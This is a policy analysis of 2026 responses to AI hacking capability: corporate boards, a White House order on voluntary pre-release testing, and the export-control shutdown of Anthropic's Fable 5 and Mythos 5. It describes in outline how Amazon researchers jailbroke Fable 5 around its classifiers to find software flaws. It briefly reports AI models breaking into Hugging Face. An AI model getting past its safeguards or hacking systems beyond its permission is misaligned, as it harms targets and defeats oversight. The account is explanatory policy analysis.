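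A board that spent its whole security budget on faster patching would leave most of the usual ways into its company's systems unchanged. Zukis and Webb cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of cases and through stolen or misused login details in 22%.

### When access depends on nationality

Until June, companies had mostly worried about other people using powerful models against them. After the Commerce Department's order against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers also had to ask which of their own staff could lawfully use a model. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export, known as a deemed export, even if that person is in the United States.

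Because Anthropic shut down both models, its customers did not have to sort their employees by nationality that week. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to prepare to do so in future. Blocking an employee's login is easier than controlling software that can send requests to a model automatically, such as a sales platform or a coding tool. The employee who benefits from that software may not know which model it uses. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have come to rely on Fable 5, which had been out for less than two weeks, without anyone deciding to.

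For the manufacturer, the work would go roughly as follows:

- **Access checks:** It lists every tool that can reach a frontier model, then the employees, contractors and foreign subsidiaries that use each one. A personnel file that confirms someone's right to work may not be enough, and contractors may not have a file at all.
- **Contract terms:** It finds out whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer intervenes. Sensible additions would be a duty to stop doing so and to give prompt notice of any restriction.
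- **Fallback models:** It chooses a substitute in advance and checks it against customer contracts, data rules and its own quality tests.
- **Records:** It notes when access ended and which model took over.

A company's choice of fallback depends on what it fears losing. An older Claude model was good enough in June because Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. That fallback would not have helped a defence contractor after February, when the government turned against Anthropic as a supplier. A second US developer would solve that problem but is subject to the same export rules. A downloadable model on the company's own computers is harder to switch off, but some of the strongest, such as Kimi K3, are Chinese, and US bank supervisors were asking about Chinese models by October.

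Companies outside the US had more reason to worry, since all their staff might lose access at once. In *The Mythos Effect*, written for the Governance Institute of Australia, Popovski used the suspension to argue that boards should treat AI as a strategic risk. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate advised boards to consider how much they depend on particular AI suppliers and which foreign governments might influence those suppliers.

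### What companies actually did

The best before-and-after evidence comes from two NACD surveys, which asked directors to name up to five top issues for their boards in the next quarter. In the first, which ended six days before Anthropic's announcement, 54% of 108 directors of listed companies chose AI and 38% chose cybersecurity threats (Sikora, 2026, *NACD Quarterly Survey*). In the second half of June, Sikora found that 65% of 132 directors chose AI and 43% chose cybersecurity threats. Sikora called the cybersecurity figure a record and named Mythos as a clear cause.

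The samples are too small to be sure of that. If they were random, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −1 to +24 percentage points for AI and from −7 to +18 for cybersecurity. The share of directors choosing AI had been rising for more than a year, from 27% in early 2025. The share choosing geopolitics also fell by ten points between the two surveys, which left directors room to choose something else.

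By contrast, the share of private-company directors who chose cybersecurity fell from 43% of 56 respondents in March to 39% of 76 in June (NACD, 2026). Across both groups of directors, the share rose only slightly, from 40% to 42%. Mythos clearly reached many boards, as Australian companies had told their regulators. But the surveys are only weak evidence that it made cybersecurity a higher priority, and they do not measure what boards did afterwards.

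There is less evidence of what companies have done. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, relayed a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that many financial institutions were setting up command centres and procedures for deciding which flaws to handle first. The finding as relayed gives no figure, and Deloitte sells help with such work. On supplier contracts, insurance terms and nationality checks, the only evidence is advice from the law firms, which don't say how many clients have followed it.

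Securities filings don't yet show whether companies have responded to Mythos. Fortune's *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (2025) reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies had listed AI as a material risk in their annual reports, with reputation as the main worry. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), from a law firm that sues companies on behalf of investors, puts the figure at 85% for the 100 largest US companies. Both counts date from 2025, before Mythos.

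A company can add a paragraph about AI-driven attacks to its filings without spending anything on defence, so later filings will need careful reading. But changes in wording can be informative. MoFo's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026) explains that a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the risk has materialised, so a change from "could" to "has" may indicate that it has. In early 2027, most companies whose financial year ends in December will file their first annual reports since the Mythos announcement.

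## The White House: voluntary testing before release

Boards and bank supervisors had to plan around models that developers had already decided to release. In the spring of 2026, after the Trump administration had spent more than a year mostly removing rules on AI, the White House began asking to see models before their release.

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 AI order. The order had required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests before releasing a model, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Under a separate, voluntary arrangement, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let officials run tests themselves, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The testers worked at the National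 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and NIST presented their work as building on Biden's order.

The testing unit survived the repeal, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The unit kept much of its old job, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By early 2026 the government had staff who could test frontier models, but no federal rule required developers to submit them for testing.

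### The change of course in April and May

Around the end of April, the White House's cyber office met separately with technology and security companies and with trade groups to discuss models such as Claude Mythos Preview. Economic advisers worried about anything that might delay new models, while national security officials worried about a major attack carried out with AI. Axios, citing The New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them.

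On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this "a sharp change" in the White House's approach. CAISI's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, makes the change look smaller, because the agreements extended earlier partnerships and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

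Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that by 11 May the link to the announcement on the Commerce Department's website led to an error page. A month later, a person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that CAISI had been instructed to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its own order. Neither outlet reported that the agreements had ended.

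That month Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council compared vetting AI models to approving new drugs. The comparison implied a much stronger check than CAISI's agreements, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

It is less clear than the timing suggests how much of this was a reaction to Mythos. Government testing began in 2024. Two sources told Axios that the White House was developing a plan for the Department of Defense to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, and one said this work had begun before Mythos came out. But that timing rests on a single anonymous source, and the plan concerned only models that governments would use, so it is not evidence that anyone had planned early access to every leading model before April. The order that Trump signed contains no such testing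 requirement for governments. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* described concerns over Mythos as the trigger, though the order does not mention the model. Perhaps the best guess is that officials who already wanted more testing used Mythos to persuade their colleagues.

### The cancelled signing

The White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the order, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned to warn him that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Hürriyet Daily News, citing Politico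 and other media, reported that the call surprised White House staff, who had thought Sacks supported the order. But Trump had not been keen on the order himself, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, so the call may have mattered less than it seems.

Trump signed an order in private on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios and Mitchell described it as narrower than the one he had rejected, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) called the two nearly identical. The most detailed comparison, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access, while the signed order gave it up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce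 Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult, whereas the draft had them consult the head of NIST directly.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". That probably underrates Sacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the vetting mandatory. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the voluntary design against officials who wanted to compel companies, and that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. BGR lists neither the voluntary design nor the clause among the changes after 21 May, so both were probably in the draft that Trump refused to sign. If so, Sacks had won the larger concessions before the argument became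 public.

### What the order contains

The order's official text is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2 is about defending computer networks, and Section 3 is about new models.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of Defense. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

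Only cyber ability counts towards the designation, and the benchmark doesn't test how a model tends to behave. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI can test for biological risks under its own agreements.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as a covered frontier model.
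- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property.
- It can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water.

The order does not name CAISI. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that its absence was "hard to ignore". The order does require consultation with the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST, which houses CAISI, so the unit could still take part.

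The order's clause on licensing applies only to Section 3. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This stops officials from basing licensing on Section 3 but leaves every other law unchanged. Many summaries make the clause sound broader, and Levi and colleagues applied it to the whole order. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, which the clause did not prevent.

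### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Tom's Hardware and BGR reported this timing correctly, as did CNN's report on a later part of the programme, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Many accounts, including those of Hürriyet Daily News and Axios, wrongly described the 30 days as running before a model's public release.

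Suppose a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could have the model from 1 September, 61 days before the public. If the period were instead counted back from the public release, officials would first see the model on 2 October, a day after the partners, and could hardly use their findings to help choose those partners.

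The difference disappears if a company has no partner stage and releases a model straight to the public, a case the order does not address. It may also matter less in practice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an account of the finished framework, reports that in August officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release publicly. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government one day would still be within the terms of the order.

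### If a company declines, or its model does badly

A company can decline to take part without breaking a rule or facing a penalty under the order. Levi and colleagues warn, however, that it may then be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. A company in conflict with the government may also not feel free to refuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use its role in choosing partners against such companies, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was a recent example of a company in conflict with the government, as the Department of Defense had designated it a supply-chain risk a few months earlier.

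Section 3 also attaches no consequence to a bad test result. Officials who find a dangerous ability can tell the developer, ask it to wait or add safeguards, and help direct early access to organisations that need to fix their systems. They can also use what they learn to protect the government's own networks. They can't use Section 3 to stop the release, so Hassett's comparison with drugs doesn't hold on this point. To force a company to hold back a model, they need another law, such as the one the Commerce Department used in June.

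The framework therefore works best when the developer and the government already largely agree about the danger. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview before anyone in government ordered it to. The framework is weakest with the companies that would worry officials most, because a developer that thinks the risks are exaggerated has less reason to submit a model or to delay release if the result is bad.

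### Gold Eagle

Section 2 of the order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, with help from the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry. The White House launched it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. It is partly meant to address duplication. If several companies use powerful models to search the same widely used program for flaws, they may all find the same one and report it to the few people who maintain the program.

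Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle, anonymously if they like, through a website run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). A senior White House official told reporters that the flaws would be validated, and that engineers from government and industry would prioritize them and work on fixes. Gold noted that the volunteers who maintain open-source software often lack the time or money to secure it, so extra engineers may help more than additional reports would.

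Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that at the launch the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. These gaps are important because the project collects information that attackers would want. Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate, because the main federal protections for companies that share such information were then due to expire on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

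### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the early-access framework by their 1 August deadline, and the White House then decided not to publish it. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

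On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through the framework with officials in Washington, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials did not let them scan or photograph it. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that all three, and Meta, had yet to see the details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed enough from the draft.

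Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it, mostly through Axios. It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't define either term clearly. In September, one source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise, but it is little help to developers who haven't seen it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, which could last up to 30 days. During that time, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

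The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, although the order itself does not. The exclusion is strange from a security point of view, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after release as it could a closed one, so only a check before release could prevent the harm. However, some of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA a month before release.

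There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions, and perhaps the threshold, secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. That argument does not justify hiding who reviews a model, how a company applies or what happens afterwards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the rules.

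Secrecy also helps the companies already involved. A developer that was not at the meeting has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it can't read about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September and does not seem to have done so since.

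### Submissions, incidents and complaints

Companies had begun submitting models before the framework existed. Forlini reported that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Astra was an obvious candidate because it was the first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk on OpenAI's own scale.

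These cases suggest that leading developers are willing to take part, but they are not evidence that the reviews make any difference. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted. The public would not necessarily know if the government had asked for changes to Astra, if it had found nothing, or if a company had refused to take part.

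The final framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when their models misbehave, according to Axios. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had done something similar three times. Some such incidents happen during testing, before a model is released. Congress had passed no law on such reporting, and existing state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

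In early August, some members of Congress attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The White House also seems to have had trouble coordinating within the administration. On 12 October it was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials to work under the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. An official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a story in The Information. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA reported that it had a role in the framework after all, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes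 that role as leading the unclassified evaluations.

Attention had meanwhile moved to the Accord of 29 September. Crowell & Moring interpreted it as a shift from government scrutiny towards companies policing themselves, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Too weak, or too slow?

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but called voluntary frameworks "not enough". He wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Elizabeth Warren had made a similar complaint in her second letter to Treasury. The events of June only partly support them. The government did restrict two models that month, but it had to use an export law, with no published test that a model had to pass and no deadline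 for a decision. A law written for the purpose could set both a test and a deadline.

Sacks and his allies feared instead that any review would slow American companies and help China. Most of the companies did not say so in public. Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Google and Anthropic called it an important step, and the industry's main software lobby said roughly the same. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes the lobby's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, praising the order's "voluntary and phased approach". Companies that have to deal with the administration may not be fully candid, and some of them had pushed for 14 days.

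A company that waits 30 days to release a model could lose its lead over an American rival that declines to wait. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's exercises within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement. The wait seems to matter less for the lead over China. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network takeover by late July, more than three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done it, so a 30-day wait would have taken up less than a third of that gap. Holding back every release by a month would leave a company only one month behind where it would have been, however many models it released.

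That last point depends on development continuing as usual during the review, which the framework may prevent. If a company has to limit its employees' access to its best model for 30 days, it can't fully use that model to build the next one, and the delays could add up. Sacks's objection is stronger against this requirement than against early access itself. Cooksey raised a different worry, that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

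## The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's June order forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, which the voluntary testing order could not have done. The department does not seem to have published its evidence for imposing the order or for withdrawing it 18 days later.

### Before the launch

Some security officials were unhappy with Anthropic before anyone reported a jailbreak. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. The company then added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. *SK Telecom named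 as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware) dates the cutoff to a few days before the June order. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China.

The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched Fable 5. It is less clear whether anyone asked Anthropic to delay the launch. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That may refer only to the calls of 12 June, when Fable 5 had already been out for three days. Axios also reported that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch (*They screwed us*, 2026). The US government and AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

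### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing.

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. The same day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan's sources on the Amazon side. According to POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), another person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company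 was answering a request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, not publicly identified, had also called officials by Friday morning.

On Friday 12 June, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met to discuss the model. Officials reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the early afternoon and held three calls with him. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

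The two sides disagree about how much choice Anthropic had. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate. People close to Anthropic say it received a call at 1 pm that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true, because the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not arrive until 5:21 pm, almost three hours after that deadline. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm, roughly one day after Jassy's call.

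### How export law reached a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first consulting the public on a rule. The department has often used these letters to stop US companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

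The deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary work visa would therefore have needed a licence to use Mythos 5, while a Canadian colleague with a green card would not.

It is much less clear that using a chatbot counts as an export of any kind. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and only the answer reaches Canada. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

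- **Weights:** These are the numbers that make up the model. They are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign staff, possibly including those who could fix the safeguards.
- **Outputs:** An answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
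- **Access:** This means any use of the running model. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet.

Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, which in practice meant restricting access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from between 2009 and 2014 in which the department's export office treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. The opinions were still on the office's website in June. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

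The department's best reply is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that can ask enough questions may acquire some of the technology this way without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code even though a patient expert can work out the source code from it. The analogy is helpful but doesn't settle the matter, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories distil its models.

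Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed that provision's interagency and public-notice process. The other provision covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using the provision to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

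Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" on 15 June, but he had to guess the legal basis because Bloomberg did not publish the letter until the next day. Most lawyers who commented later were more sceptical. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

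The order cut off all users because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check their nationality. Officials seem to have wanted that result. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a US official, that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is accurate, the ban on foreign nationals was mainly a legal route to a shutdown that the department had no obvious power to order directly.

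### Two accounts of the evidence

Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Officials anonymously gave varying reasons. One told Axios that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

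These reasons call for different remedies. A better safeguard would address the jailbreak but wouldn't protect the government's own networks. The jailbreak also doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Concern about who those users were explains it better, although officials may have wanted to restrict both versions of the same model.

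According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

| Who | What they had seen | What they concluded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
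| Amazon | Its own researchers' tests | The jailbreak gave users information they could use in a cyberattack | Herrera and Nolan |
| White House officials | Amazon's findings, which they had run past the NSA | They had "proof" | POLITICO |
| Anthropic | A demonstration, and a report that it believed was the basis for the order | The flaws were minor and other models could find them | Anthropic |
| Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security | Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her | The government's response was out of proportion | Axios |

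The NSA's view matters most because it was the government's main check on Amazon's claims. The agency told the White House that Fable 5's safeguards could be stripped away, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). That would be much more serious than the narrow jailbreak Anthropic described. But the NSA had at most about a day to do its analysis and did not publish it.

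Anthropic published more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It disclosed something its first statement had left out: in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Three of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

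These results are good evidence that the demonstration itself was harmless. They are weaker evidence of what the same jailbreak might achieve on a harder target, because strong and weak models can both complete an easy task. A better test would use the jailbreak on difficult flaws, such as the browser flaws in ExploitBench, and check whether Fable 5 got further than GPT-5.5. Neither side seems to have published such a test.

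Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Moussouris said the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. Dozens of security practitioners also objected to the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported their view that the jailbreak reports showed no unique hacking ability. Moussouris's opinion is more useful because she had read Amazon's report, but Anthropic chose to show it to her.

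Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it has also invested $13 billion in the company and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It offered Fable 5 through its own cloud service, so Amazon lost business from the shutdown. Deliberate sabotage therefore looks unlikely, though the finding could still be wrong.

Jassy had also told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models, yet the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. This position is coherent because a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage. But it depends on the jailbreak giving access to those extra abilities, and Anthropic denied that it did.

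### What changed in 18 days

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks had stalled by Tuesday, and the order was still in place. On 18 June the four House members asked Lutnick which tests the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what would persuade him to lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June.

On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter granting partial clearance. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex listed the organisations, and neither their foreign employees nor Anthropic's needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 stayed off the market, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the department cared mainly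 about who was using a model, because it could check a list of organisations but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

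The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, and that agency heads then gradually approved the later ones.

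This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the government had to shut the model down. CAISI may have meant only that they were strong by industry standards, but it has not published its tests.

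No published test therefore supports either the order or its withdrawal. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers a single technique. Anthropic also says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the general risk of a jailbreak probably changed little between 12 and 30 June.

Anthropic's commitments to the government changed more. It promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help with the testing. It also promised computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the order of 2 June had asked companies to do much of it voluntarily.

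Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability. But Anthropic had also told officials, in its own defence, that the technique was relatively simple, which would make it more severe on this scale. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have seen where they disagreed.

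### The precedent

Export law gave the government a quick way to stop a company that disagreed with it. If the NSA was right about Fable 5, a slower process could have left a powerful hacking tool available to the public for weeks. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so under a fair and transparent law. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe.

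The order also took the models away from people using them for defence. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aims because it shut out allies just when they needed the models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Chinese developers benefited. Within a day, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 and presented the ban as evidence that foreign customers could not rely on American models, according to aicentral's *Investor and Informant*.

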